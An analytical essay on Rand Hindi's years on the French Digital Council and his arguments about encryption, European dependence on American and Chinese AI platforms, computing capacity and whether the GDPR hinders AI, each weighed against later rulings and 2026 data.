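# Rand Hindi on data sovereignty, European tech independence and the French Digital Council

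## Hindi's role on the French Digital Council

Rand Hindi, a French entrepreneur with a doctorate in bioinformatics, founded Snips, which made voice assistants, and later co-founded Zama, which develops homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data without decrypting them. In 2016 and 2017 he sat on the French Digital Council (Conseil national du numérique, or CNNum), an independent commission that advised the French government on digital policy. In that time the Council took public positions on a state file of biometric data, encryption, the movement of data within Europe, and transfers of personal data to the United States. Hindi led the work on encryption and gave evidence for the opinion on data movement. The Council's records list him only as a member for the other two subjects.

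### What the Council could do

A decree of 29 April 2011 created the Council. The Journal officiel's *Décret no 2012-1400 du 13 décembre 2012* (2012) widened its remit and still applied when Hindi joined. It tasked the Council with independently forming and publishing opinions on any question about the effect of digital technology on society and the economy. The government could consult the Council on a draft law or regulation but did not have to, and the decree did not oblige ministers to follow the Council's advice.

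The Council had thirty unpaid members, half of them women, who served renewable three-year terms. The minister for the digital economy proposed the members and the President of the Republic appointed them. The ministry also provided the secretariat and paid the running costs. The Council could write what it liked, but it did not choose its own members, which became important in December 2017. In its activity report for 2017, the Conseil national du numérique (2018) reported a permanent staff of only eleven and a budget of only 86,953 euros.

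The Conseil national du numérique's *Règlement intérieur* (2017), its internal rules, allowed the Council to take up a subject without a minister's request. A working group prepared the text with help from the secretariat's staff, and the full Council then adopted it by a majority of votes cast, with a quorum of twenty. The president, the vice-presidents and the secretary general spoke for the Council and could delegate that right. Other members could speak in their capacity as members only in the Council's own communications.

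The Council's opinions are collective texts, even where Hindi led the group behind them, so they do not necessarily reflect his own views. The lack of a published dissent does not prove that he agreed with everything, because a dissenting text needed the support of five members and the approval of the bureau (the president and vice-presidents, who ran the Council week by week).

### From February 2016 to December 2017

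Hindi was not on the 2013–2016 Council, whose members are listed in its report for 2015 (Conseil national du numérique, 2016). A presidential decree of 8 February 2016 renewed the membership, and the new Council first met in full on 26 February. The Conseil national du numérique's *Rapport d’activité 2016* (2017) lists him among the new members as founder of Snips. He was almost certainly one of the original appointments, because the list fills all thirty seats and still includes two people who had resigned in January 2017, leaving no vacancy for him to have filled later.

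His recorded activity in 2017 centred on artificial intelligence and encryption. In January he gave evidence on AI to the parliamentary office that assesses science and technology, and in March he spoke to the French medical association about the future of health. A report on AI from the same month lists him as co-leader of the Council's work on the subject. In October, when the Council opened a public consultation on online platforms, he took part in a debate with AlgoTransparency, a project that studies recommendation algorithms.

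A decree of 8 December 2017 then shortened Council members' terms to two years and divided the thirty seats equally among business, universities and civil society. The government presented the new members on 11 December, with the investor Marie Ekeland as president. Hindi kept a seat. The Conseil national du numérique's *Penser demain*, a brochure introducing the members, lists him among the ten from business, with "artificial intelligence" and "privacy" as his subjects.

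One of the ten from civil society was Rokhaya Diallo, a journalist and film-maker known for her work on racism. Politicians attacked her appointment over her statements about state racism, and the government asked Ekeland to revise the membership. On 19 December, eight days after the presentation, the members resigned together. The Conseil national du numérique's published log of meetings for that year lists all thirty, including Hindi and Diallo. It shows that Hindi left with the others but includes no reasons, so his view of the dispute can't be determined from it.

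The Prime Minister appointed thirty new members to the Council by a decree of 29 May 2018, according to the Conseil national du numérique's *Nouvellement constitué, le collège du CNNum se réunit en plénière* (2018). Later biographies call Hindi a former member. A decree of 4 September 2025 turned the Council into the French AI and Digital Council, which has two co-chairs and fifteen members, according to that body's *The AI and Digital Council*.

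### Encryption, where Hindi led

In August 2016 the French interior minister, Bernard Cazeneuve, and his German counterpart, Thomas de Maizière, called for a European initiative to limit encryption to help fight terrorism. Several Council members replied in *Le Monde* on 22 August, with outside experts such as Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, then head of the French data-protection authority. They argued that a backdoor, a flaw built in deliberately so that the police can read encrypted messages, makes everyone less secure because criminals and foreign intelligence services can use it too. They also expected backdoors to do little against the tiny minority of users the police were after.

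The Council then opened its own inquiry and put Hindi in charge of the working group. Unlike the Council's opinions, the short statement he signed in the Conseil national du numérique's report for 2016 is evidence of his own position. He argues that mass surveillance is getting cheaper as computing power grows, AI improves and storage prices fall. He describes encryption as a defence against arbitrary action by states and against companies' growing control over people's lives. He grants that a frightened society will be tempted to put security first, but asks for collective reflection instead of a series of measures passed in the heat of the moment.

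Hindi makes a good argument about the cost of surveillance but leaves part of it unstated. If following one suspect takes up several officers for a week, the police have to choose whom to follow. Once software can follow everyone, a limited budget no longer forces them to choose, though encryption makes surveillance somewhat more expensive again.

The Council's full opinion, *Prédiction, chiffrement et libertés*, came out in September 2017, while the new parliament was considering an antiterrorism bill. By then, President Macron had joined the British prime minister, Theresa May, in asking for better access to encrypted content. According to its own summary, the Council called for the mass adoption of encryption by citizens, companies and public bodies, and for a judge to be involved whenever a security measure affects a liberty. It also raised the possibility of a right to an explanation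 when an algorithm makes predictions about a person.

The Council answered the police's main complaint by saying that encryption is not an insurmountable obstacle to an investigation, since officers can get around it when they target a particular suspect. An interior ministry could reply that this is slow and expensive and sometimes fails. That is probably true, but the expense also prevents the state from doing it to everyone, so the underlying disagreement is about whether the state should be able to read messages cheaply.

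It is unclear how much of the opinion is Hindi's. He led the group and presented the video that the Council made to explain the subject. Two sentences from his signed statement, on arbitrary states and on companies, reappear word for word among the recommendations of September 2017. The Council may have adopted his wording, or he may have signed wording that the group and the staff had worked out together. Five members and six staff attended the group's meeting of 20 June 2017, so he was almost certainly not writing alone. He also had a business interest, since Snips presented privacy as an advantage of its product. The internal rules required members to declare holdings in digital companies.

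### Free flow of data, where the Council consulted him

In January 2017 the European Commission announced plans for a European data economy. One aim was to lift data localisation rules, the national laws that require organisations to keep certain data inside the country. The Council examined the question on its own initiative, with the law professor Célia Zolynski in charge, and published its opinion on 28 April.

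The French Digital Council supported the free movement of data but thought the Commission had misidentified the barriers to it. In two follow-up notes that July, the Council argued that localisation laws affect only a very small amount of data, and that most data stay in one country because customers prefer it. It saw lock-in, where a supplier makes it difficult for customers to take their data elsewhere, as the larger barrier. The Council also wanted guarantees on security standards and on the authorities' access to data before Europe abolished any localisation rules.

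As a remedy, the opinion proposed a right to portability for non-personal data, such as the readings from a factory's machines. Individuals and companies could retrieve the data generated by their use of a service and move it to a competitor. The Council rejected the alternative of making such data property. An owner can exclude others, and the firm best placed to claim ownership would often be the one already holding the data, so a property right could make lock-in worse. Under portability, the supplier keeps its copy and the customer gets one too. The opinion also recommended revising the EU's database directive to allow wider access, treating some data as shared infrastructure, and encouraging companies to pool data voluntarily.

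The effect of such a right on European independence is uncertain. It lets a French company leave an American cloud provider for a French one, but it makes the opposite move just as easy. Europe becomes more independent only if its providers are good enough to attract the customers who become free to switch.

The July page lists "Rand Hindi, Fondateur, Snips" among the around thirty people the Council heard for this work. They include a vice-president of the French cloud company OVH, officials from the state's cybersecurity agency, and the legal delegate of Syntec Numérique, the trade body for French digital-services firms. Several other Council members are also listed, each under a company title. The Council's log shows that Hindi also attended the working group's meeting of 25 April, three days before publication. He was a witness and at least an occasional participant, but nothing identifies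 him as an author.

### The biometric file and the Privacy Shield

On 30 October 2016 the government published a decree adding identity cards to TES (*titres électroniques sécurisés*, secure electronic documents), a database that had covered passports for more than eight years. The expanded database would eventually hold civil-status details, physical descriptions and biometric data for nearly 60 million people. The government said it wanted to fight document fraud and simplify administration.

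A week later the Council asked the government to suspend the decree and opened an online consultation to make up for the lack of debate. In its December opinion, the Council reported that it had been unable to confirm any need to store the biometric data centrally. It found that most of the promised gains did not depend on merging the passport and identity-card records, and that the merger brought considerable risks, including theft and the use of the data for new purposes. Yann Bonnet, the secretary general, warned that the file could eventually lead to mass identification of the population by facial recognition.

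The Council wanted the decree to stay suspended until a public debate had compared other technical designs. It also proposed that the state carry out an impact study before any technology project with significant effects on the public, similar to the assessments in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The government had two of its agencies audit the system's security. The Council repeated its concerns after reading the audit in February 2017 and raised the issue again that July in a letter to the new interior minister, Gérard Collomb, but as an advisory body it could do little else. The Council's president and staff handled the meetings on TES, and the records show no role for Hindi in the work beyond his seat on the Council that issued the opinion.

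His connection with the Privacy Shield statement is weaker still. The Privacy Shield was an agreement that let companies transfer Europeans' personal data to the United States. On 19 September 2017 the Council called for its renegotiation, joining Europe's data-protection authorities, a delegation from the European Parliament and many rights groups. The Council objected that the agreement had too many grey areas and too few guarantees. It also warned that a court could annul the agreement on the same grounds as its predecessor, and companies would then lose the legal certainty it was supposed to give them. The Court of Justice of the European Union did annul the Privacy Shield in July 2020.

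The statement is poor evidence for Hindi's views on transatlantic data transfers. He is not on the attendance lists for the Council's two meetings on the subject in July 2017. The statement was a press release, which the bureau could adopt without a vote of the full membership, and he did not sit on the bureau.

### Sovereignty, independence and individual control

Debates about European technology often confuse three aims that these texts help to separate. Data sovereignty is the power of a state or the European Union to decide whose law applies to its data and who controls them. It was at stake in the Privacy Shield because data sent to the United States become subject to American law. Technological independence is the ability to build, run and set rules for key technology without relying on foreign suppliers. A country can have strict data laws and still lack this independence, for instance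 if French hospitals keep their records in France but use American software. Individual control is a person's power over data about themselves, which a state can protect or override.

In the statement he signed for the Conseil national du numérique's 2017 report, Hindi wrote that encryption is necessary for states to keep their sovereignty and for companies to guard against industrial espionage, but above all for citizens to live without fear that someone is intercepting their conversations. All three have an interest in keeping foreign intelligence services out of their communications.

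Data sovereignty and individual control over data diverge when a state watches its own citizens. TES is a French file, held by a French ministry under French law, so it raises little objection on grounds of data sovereignty. But keeping the data in France does not help a person who fears that the police will one day search the file by face. That person might get better protection from an encrypted messaging app made in California, which would give them more control over their conversations but leave France more dependent on a foreign supplier and the French police less able to read the messages.

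## The argument that Europe depends on American and Chinese AI platforms

In March 2017 a working group that Hindi co-led warned that French companies could end up only consuming AI built abroad. Hindi, Janin and colleagues (2017) argued in *Anticiper les impacts économiques et sociaux de l’intelligence artificielle* that a few American and Asian companies held the data and computing power that AI needs, and could use them to come between European firms and their customers. Later events have mostly supported the warning, though partly for reasons the group did not foresee. Its remedies now look weaker than the warning, because they dealt with data but not computing power.

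### Two months of work for two ministers

Two secretaries of state asked for the work, one for digital technology and the other for higher education and research. They brought researchers, start-ups and established companies into several working groups, which had two months to prepare a national AI strategy. This background comes from the foreword to *Anticipating the Economic and Social Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the English presentation of the report by France Stratégie, the government's own think tank. Each group had one leader from the administration, in this case Lionel Janin of France Stratégie, and one from the private sector, in this case Hindi. The government presented the whole strategy on 21 March 2017.

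Four rapporteurs drafted the text, three from the French Digital Council's secretariat and one from France Stratégie. The group had more than twenty other members and heard 45 witnesses, including two from Google and one from IBM. The official edition by Hindi and colleagues carries a notice that the opinions are the authors' and not the government's. Like the Council's opinions, the text is collective and not a statement of Hindi's own views. He had a commercial interest in the subject, because one of the group's main examples of a future gatekeeper was Amazon's Alexa, a voice assistant like those that Snips made.

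### From open algorithms to foreign control

The argument starts with machine learning, in which software learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Machine learning needs algorithms, data and computing power. Google, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and China's Baidu had released AI software for anyone to use, so Hindi and colleagues concluded that access to algorithms was no longer the problem. They thought a mediocre algorithm could beat a good one if it was better trained. Data and computing power were still scarce, and the group considered data the more important of the two.

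It also explained that a company like Google gives its software away because outside developers improve it for free, while the company keeps the data that make it useful. The digital giants had collected those data in very large home markets and across many industries, which let them combine information from different sectors. Only a few companies, such as Google, Amazon and IBM, also had enough computing power to sell AI services to other businesses over the internet.

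The group used the term platformisation for the process by which a digital company becomes the unavoidable intermediary between businesses and their customers. Booking, Airbnb and Uber had already done this in travel and transport. The group thought Alexa could do the same for shops and services in general, because people would order through the device in their living room. The group's other example was Watson, IBM's system for answering questions in ordinary language. The American law firm Baker & Hostetler was using a legal version, Ross, in its bankruptcy work.

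These examples are less alike than grouping them together suggests. Alexa could influence which shop gets an order, so a shop might lose its direct contact with customers. Ross only helped lawyers with their research, and their firms still dealt with their own clients. A company can depend heavily on a supplier that doesn't come between it and its customers.

Finally, the intermediary keeps much of the value of each market it enters, and tax receipts at home fall. The group also expected France to lose control over the rules, because it is very hard to change how a technology works once foreign companies have established it abroad. The group called this a loss of sovereignty, although it concerns technological independence more than control over data.

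The car industry was its most detailed example. The group said software made up 40% of a vehicle's added value and could reach 70% within ten years as cars became self-driving. If a car's added value is €10,000, software accounts for €4,000 at 40%, leaving €6,000 for everything else, such as the engine and the design. At 70%, only €3,000 is left. A carmaker that buys all its software would therefore see its own part fall by half unless the car's total added value doubled, while one that writes its own would keep the full €10,000.

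The group did not predict which of these would happen. It asked whether carmakers could develop good enough AI, and whether drivers would prefer a car with the manufacturer's software or a digital company's. It expected the larger share to go to whichever company the public came to see as the car's brand. It gave no source for the 40% or 70% figures, so the example works better as an illustration of the stakes than as a forecast.

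### Remedies built around data

The group made seven recommendations. The first three were about work: a national consultation on the effects of AI, an overhaul of lifelong training, and criteria for judging which tasks machines can and should take over. The other four dealt with data and the adoption of AI:

- Make organisations aware that their data are an essential resource for training AI.
- Encourage companies of all sizes to develop and use AI, mainly through themed networks that would provide data under controlled conditions and make it easier to run experiments.
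- Continue and step up the opening of public and semi-public data.
- Study the free movement of data between countries and between companies, and define the conditions for it.

France's health databases recorded 1.2 billion care forms, 500 million medical procedures and 11 million hospital stays a year. Few countries have medical records on that scale in one system, and a company could use them to train, for example, software that helps with diagnosis.

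But opening data does not by itself favour French companies. If Google can use the same health records as a start-up in Lyon, it may profit more from them because it has more computing power. The group partly anticipated this, since it wanted organisations that share data to keep control over how the data is used or receive a fair return. The right to data portability that the Council proposed the following month had a similar weakness.

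A more serious omission is computing power, which the group named as one of the two scarce inputs. None of the seven recommendations would have given Europe more of it, perhaps because other working groups covered research and the transfer of technology to industry.

The chapters on employment were more reassuring than much of the debate at the time. Citing a study by a French advisory council on employment, the group expected AI to change the content of about half of all jobs but threaten fewer than one in ten. It wanted workers to get more training and keep the power to overrule the machines they work with.

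A subgroup on legal questions saw no pressing need for new laws on AI. It thought existing law and private contracts could handle most problems, and it wanted France and the EU to let the technology mature before legislating. This is hard to reconcile with the main report's fear of losing control over the rules, because a technology may be difficult to change once it is established.

### The premises in late 2026

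The group was writing about the software that developers use to build models, much of which is still free, but the best AI models are no longer open. The leading companies now sell access to finished models and keep secret the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's customers can't retrain its proprietary models independently. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that proprietary models account for about 70% of use, a figure from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many models. European companies therefore lack access to the most valuable software as well as to data and computing power, which makes the dependence deeper than the group expected.

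Some companies publish their models' weights, and the best of these open-weight models are Chinese. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese models made up 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, against 15.8% for American ones. Tanner and colleagues also give totals of 818 million downloads for Chinese models, 601 million for American ones and 141 million for European ones. A French hospital can run a Chinese model on its own computers without sending any data to a foreign company, but it still depends on a Chinese company for the next version and probably on an American one for the chips.

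Computing power has become a main constraint, while private data matter less than the group thought. Companies trained the general language models largely on text from the public web, which a European company could also collect, but processing it takes enormous numbers of chips. *RAND Europe's response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Shamir and Negele, 2025) cites an estimate that in March 2025 the United States had 74.4% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, China 14.1% and the EU 4.8%. The estimate covers only 10–20% of such machines and over-represents government ones, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the gap is large enough that the ranking probably holds.

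Countries can still bargain with data. Iceland, for instance, gave OpenAI access to high-quality data in a partnership to preserve the Icelandic language. Meinhardt and colleagues describe this as a way for countries without much capital to trade data for access to AI. French health records might be useful in the same way.

The group was right about the danger of powerful intermediaries but wrong about some of the companies. Meinhardt and colleagues examine the five American companies that dominate the sale of "sovereign" AI to governments: Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud division and OpenAI. IBM is not among them, and neither Nvidia nor OpenAI featured in the 2017 argument. Most of the five are suppliers behind the scenes, more like Ross than Alexa. A bank that rents an American model still has its own customers but may find switching expensive. For example, moving from Nvidia's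 chips to a rival's can mean rewriting a lot of code. OpenAI is closer to the group's idea of a platform, because the public uses ChatGPT directly and governments are building it into schools and public services.

Europe has kept more control over the rules than the group feared. Under the EU's AI Act, foreign companies must also meet safety and fundamental-rights requirements to access the European market. A region can therefore regulate technology it did not build, but it can't use such a law to make a foreign company keep supplying it. Britain had no say when OpenAI shelved Stargate UK, a planned data-centre project. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues take such promises as an admission that the companies' European services are still exposed to American law.

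The group was most clearly wrong about the speed of progress. It distinguished narrow AI, which performs one specific task, from "semi-strong" AI, which can handle more general tasks by understanding their context. It did not expect semi-strong AI for several decades. A single language model can now translate a contract, write software and explain a medical result. Shamir and Negele cite METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which found that the length of the tasks AI can complete on its own was doubling about every seven months.

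This mistake strengthens the group's warning. The group had argued that more general AI would favour large platforms because they have data and customers in many sectors. A French company that sells narrow software for one industry now competes with general models that can do much of the same work, and it has had far less time to prepare than the group assumed.

### Europe's plans for computing capacity

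The European Commission now treats computing power as a priority. Its InvestAI programme aims to raise up to €200 billion for AI. The largest projects are "gigafactories", data centres that would each use about 100,000 advanced chips to train the most capable models. In early 2026, Tanner and colleagues estimated that up to five of these sites would cost €20 billion in public and private money. The Commission also wants its Cloud and AI Development Act to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

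These sums are large for Europe but not for the industry. The American company xAI already had more than 200,000 chips in a single cluster, Colossus, in 2025. American and Emirati partners are planning a campus in Abu Dhabi that would have up to two million chips in its final phase. Five gigafactories with 100,000 chips each would have 500,000 in total, a quarter as many, though chips of different generations are not directly comparable.

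Tripling capacity may not stop Europe's share from shrinking. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, project that the world's AI data centres will need 68 gigawatts of power in 2027 and 327 gigawatts in 2030, nearly five times as much. Shamir and Negele therefore recommend that the EU aim for a share of the world's AI computing power, such as 10% by 2028 and 15% by 2030. They also point out that many ordinary data centres add no AI computing power.

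Slow permitting is an obstacle, as well as money. Data centres in the EU wait more than 48 months on average for permits and energy authorisations, whereas xAI built Colossus in 122 days. Shamir and Negele propose special zones where electricity is plentiful, such as in France and the Nordic countries. Projects there that meet set standards would get an answer within about 120 days.

### Independence or interdependence

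People in this debate mainly disagree about how much Europe needs to own and how far it can trust others to supply the rest. Hardly anyone wants Europe to make everything itself. Even supporters of EuroStack, a campaign for European digital infrastructure that has called for about €300 billion over ten years, want shared capacity rather than a complete European supply chain.

Shamir and Negele want Europe to become indispensable instead of independent. European data centres would still need chips that American companies control, so building them would not end the dependence. But if a large part of the world's AI ran on European soil, European governments would have more leverage in negotiations for chips and models. This could help even if American companies owned the data centres, because the chips would come partly under European law. Shamir and Negele acknowledge that American export rules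 might still apply to the chips.

Europe has one indispensable company, the Dutch firm ASML, which dominates the market for the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips. Tanner and colleagues consider it an exception on a continent that imports more than 80% of its digital technology.

They propose "managed interdependence", because almost no country can supply all the minerals, energy, chips, networks, data, models and skilled people that AI needs. A government should work out where it is most exposed, find more than one supplier, and insist on technical standards that make switching possible. It should build at home mainly where it has a realistic chance of success, which for most countries means applications. Meinhardt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend open models as one way to reduce dependence.

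American technology companies have an interest in this advice because it means that Europe will keep buying from them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft donate to the Brookings Institution, which published the work by Tanner and colleagues. Those three companies and Nvidia have also funded the Stanford institute where Meinhardt and colleagues work. Both institutions say that donors do not influence their findings. Meinhardt and colleagues are critical of their funders, and conclude that the "sovereign" products these companies sell often deepen the dependence they are supposed to reduce.

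A partnership between India and the United Arab Emirates shows how interdependence can work. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) describes their agreement to build a supercomputer in India with Emirati money and American chips. India gets computing power it would struggle to build alone, and its own data rules apply to the machine.

But the Emirates' experience is also the best reply to the case for interdependence. The country at first worked with both American and Chinese companies, as advocates of diversification would recommend. In 2023 the Biden administration restricted exports to it because of its links with Chinese firms. The Emirates then cut back on Chinese technology, came to rely more on the United States, and aligned its security standards with American ones. It has reportedly spent $148 billion on AI since the start of 2024. Joshi thinks its investments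 have given it some influence in Washington, but they have not made it independent.

Europe could face the same kind of pressure, because a country bargains from a weak position if it can't manage without what the other side is selling. Europe can use competition between Microsoft and Google to get a better price, but that doesn't protect it from a decision by the American government, which has authority over both companies. Buying from China instead would make Europe dependent on China.

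The reply is convincing about the risk, but it doesn't show that Europe could soon produce its own advanced chips or match the best American models. A fallback would be much cheaper than full independence. European operators could run open-weight models on computers in Europe, at least for hospitals, power grids and other essential services. Nobody can take back a model a hospital has downloaded, and installed chips would keep working after an export ban. Shamir and Negele similarly write that security guarantees from allies are no substitute for infrastructure under European jurisdiction. The fallback systems would gradually fall behind the best ones, so Europe would still have to negotiate for access to those, but its hospitals would not risk losing their software if the talks failed.

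## The argument that the GDPR can win back digital territory

Five months after the working group warned about foreign platforms, Hindi argued in his own name that European law could weaken them. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Be Illegal in Europe Next Year?*, published in the American magazine *Entrepreneur* on 9 August, Hindi (2017) identified four GDPR principles that he said made it "virtually impossible to do AI as commonly practiced". He still welcomed the law, which he thought would break digital monopolies, and called it "a way to reclaim digital territory".

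Hindi overstated all four obstacles, and courts and regulators have since left AI companies much more freedom than he expected. The research on competition also weakens his argument, since it mostly finds that the GDPR hurt small companies and newcomers.

### How a privacy law could take back territory

The article starts with the Second World War, when the French and German governments used central files on citizens to find and deport Jews and other minorities. Hindi traces Europe's privacy laws back to that experience. That experience is a good reason to fear a state that keeps a large file on its own people, as critics of the TES database did, but it has little to do with competition between companies.

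The argument begins with the reach of the GDPR, which applies to companies anywhere in the world that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Hindi writes of European citizens, but the law protects people in the EU whatever their nationality. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

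The GDPR, like the AI Act, lets Europe set rules for foreign companies, but this doesn't by itself win customers for European ones. To do that, the rules have to hurt the dominant companies more than their challengers. Hindi argues this only for data portability.

### Consent and ten dinner guests

Hindi's first principle is explicit consent. He reasons that a voice is personal data, so a device that listens to a room should in theory ask everyone present before it sends their voices to the cloud. He imagines having ten people over for dinner and a Google Home asking each of them for permission. His solution is to process the voice on the device itself, as his own company's rival assistant did.

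Consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data under Article 6 of the GDPR, and any one of them is enough. The others are a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, and the "legitimate interests" of the company or someone else, unless the person's interests and rights outweigh them. The GDPR requires *explicit* consent only in particular cases, such as for health data, and even then it allows alternatives. A voice recording gets this extra protection if the device uses it to identify the speaker.

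If the host asks the Google Home for tomorrow's weather, Google can rely on its contract with the host. The guests have no such contract, but Google could claim a legitimate interest in handling a guest's voice picked up with the request. In its 2021 guidelines on voice assistants, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that an assistant doesn't need consent to carry out a spoken request. Under the separate ePrivacy Directive, which covers access to people's devices, the company needs consent to take data from the device for other purposes.

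The dinner party example still illustrates a real problem. In 2019 the Flemish broadcaster VRT listened to more than a thousand leaked Google Assistant recordings and found 153 that the device had made without anyone knowingly activating it. Google couldn't justify those recordings as responses to a user's request.

For AI training, the important question is now how much data use legitimate interest can justify. In July 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that Meta could not use it to justify personalised advertising without consent. The court also let competition authorities consider GDPR breaches when they examine a dominant company, which is probably the closest the courts have come to using the law as Hindi hoped.

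The outcome was the opposite for AI training. In June 2024 the Irish regulator asked Meta to pause a plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts. Meta did so, and the regulator asked the European Data Protection Board for guidance. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December, the Board accepted that legitimate interest can cover the development of AI models. A company must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, show that it needs the data for that purpose, and show that people's rights don't outweigh its interest. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta, which began training that month on the posts of adult users who had not objected. The law delayed the training by about a year, but Meta never had to ask each user for permission.

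### Erasing a person from a trained model

Next, Hindi discusses the right to be forgotten. A company can delete a user's account from a database, but it may already have trained a model on the user's data. He suggests that the data might survive as "outlier nodes" in the neural network, and that the company would then have to retrain the model without them, at great cost, or find an algorithm that can "unlearn" them.

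A simple average shows why deleting the record isn't enough. Suppose ten people earn an average of €3,000 a month, and one of them, who earns €12,000, asks a company to delete her data. Deleting her record doesn't change an average the company has already published. In this case the company can correct it exactly by subtracting her €12,000 from the €30,000 total and dividing the remaining €18,000 by nine, which gives a new average of €2,000.

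A neural network has no such formula. Each batch of training examples slightly changes many weights, and the effect of the next batch depends on the updated weights. One person's influence therefore spreads through the whole model and mixes with everyone else's. Hindi's "outlier nodes" is a loose description, since the data rarely sit in one place, but he was right that some of the data can survive in the model. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, got OpenAI's GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data word for word, including names, phone numbers and email addresses.

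The right to erasure in Article 17 is narrower than Hindi implies. Anyone can ask a company to erase their data, but it only has to do so in certain cases, such as when it no longer needs the data, has used them unlawfully, or has no other legal ground for using them after the person withdraws consent. It can still refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim, among other exceptions.

Under Opinion 28/2024, a trained model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, on purpose or through ordinary use, is insignificant, taking into account all the means that someone could reasonably be expected to try. Some regulators and companies had treated trained models as anonymous because they consist of numbers and not records, but the Board rejected this as a general rule. The GDPR does not apply to an anonymous model, so a person has no data in it to erase. If a company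 built its model with unlawfully processed data, a regulator can impose a fine, order the deletion of part of the training data or, in the worst case, order the deletion of the model.

This standard is more workable than the one Hindi feared because it depends on whether someone can get a person's data out of the model, whereas he worried about any trace of the data's influence. It still gives companies a reason to develop unlearning. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed dividing the training data into separate parts and training a smaller model on each. With twenty equal parts, a company that has to delete one record retrains on at most a twentieth of the data. But each small model learns from less data, which can make the combined system less accurate. Blocking answers about a person is easier, but it hides the data without removing them.

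### Moving data to a competitor

Hindi hopes that data portability will increase competition. He writes that Europeans will be able to get "all the data" a company has about them and take it to another provider, just as they keep their phone number when they change networks. He argues that if a company behaves badly, its users will leave with their data. Its AI will then get worse while its competitors' AI improves, so more users will leave and the gap will grow exponentially.

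Article 20 gives people much less than this. It covers only data that the person "provided" to the company, and only if the company processes that data automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. In their 2017 guidelines, regulators interpreted "provided" broadly. A runner can export the heart rates that a fitness watch recorded, for example, but not the health score that the company calculated from them. The company has to send data directly to a competitor only where this is technically feasible. The right of access in Article 15 is closer to "all the data", but it entitles people to a copy for themselves and not to a transfer.

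Like the Council's proposal for non-personal data, the right to data portability leaves the old provider with its copy, so a company that misbehaves would not "lose" its data as Hindi says. A user could also ask for erasure, but the company might still keep a model it had already trained. The new provider catches up a little, and the old one misses only the data it would have collected later, which is a much weaker effect than an exponential gap.

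Changing phone network is easy because people can still call everybody on the old one, which the phone number comparison leaves out. Someone who moves ten years of photos from Facebook to a new social network finds few of their friends there. The EU has since gone further with the Digital Markets Act, which since March 2024 has required the largest platforms to offer users continuous, real-time portability. It also requires the largest messaging services to work with those of competitors that ask. If Article 20 had done what Hindi expected, the EU would have had less need for these rules.

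### Explaining an automated decision

Hindi thought that the fourth principle, a "right to explanation" for automated decisions, would effectively prohibit deep learning, since nobody could say how a deep neural network had reached its answer. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos made a similar claim in January 2018, tweeting that the law was "making deep learning illegal". Synced (2018), an AI news site, collected the replies. The cardiologist Eric Topol replied that human intelligence is unexplainable too and would be illegal by the same logic. Thomas Dinsmore, who worked for the software company Cloudera, wrote that a duty to explain decisions need not affect how data scientists train their models.

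Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on them, unless a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation's main text never uses the phrase "right to explanation", and lawyers argued for years over whether Article 15 required an explanation of the particular decision or only a general description of the system.

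The Court of Justice settled much of this on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court ruled that the customer had a right to know the procedure and principles actually used to produce that result from their data. The company must explain these in terms an ordinary person can understand, so handing over a complicated formula is not enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

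The judgment confirms Hindi's view that the right exists, but not his fear about deep learning. The Court suggested that a company could tell people how much different data would have changed the result. A lender can do this without understanding how its neural network works internally. It can rerun the application with an income of €2,100 instead of €1,800 and see whether the result changes.

This method is less reliable when a model uses hundreds of facts about a person, because many different changes might reverse a refusal and the lender could choose to mention the least embarrassing one. A list of such changes also may not always reveal the "principles actually applied". The ruling therefore makes simple models more attractive for credit scoring, and lenders that prefer neural networks will probably have to defend their explanations in court.

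Most uses of deep learning fall outside Article 22. A voice assistant that mishears a song title makes no serious decision about anyone. The article also doesn't apply when a radiologist considers a program's finding and then reaches her own diagnosis. But court rulings can change what it covers. In 2023 the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even when a bank employee signs the refusal.

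### Who gained from the law

Other critics saw the same obstacles but reached the opposite conclusion about competition. The Center for Data Innovation is part of an American think tank that receives money from technology companies. Its analysts Wallace and Castro (2018) predicted in *The Impact of the EU's New Data Protection Regulation on AI* that the GDPR would put European companies at a disadvantage against North American and Asian ones, and that its restrictions on AI would do little to protect consumers. Chivot and Castro (2019) said a common European privacy framework was needed but repeated the forecast.

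The prediction is plausible for two reasons. An American company can develop a product on American users' data and adapt it for Europe later, while a start-up in Lyon usually has to comply with the GDPR from its first customer. Compliance is also partly a fixed cost. Legal work that costs €200,000 takes a fifth of the revenue of a company with sales of €1 million, but a negligible share of Google's.

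Hindi's best reply would be that a new company can build privacy in from the start, while an old one has to rebuild what it already has. Both effects are plausible, and only evidence can show which is larger.

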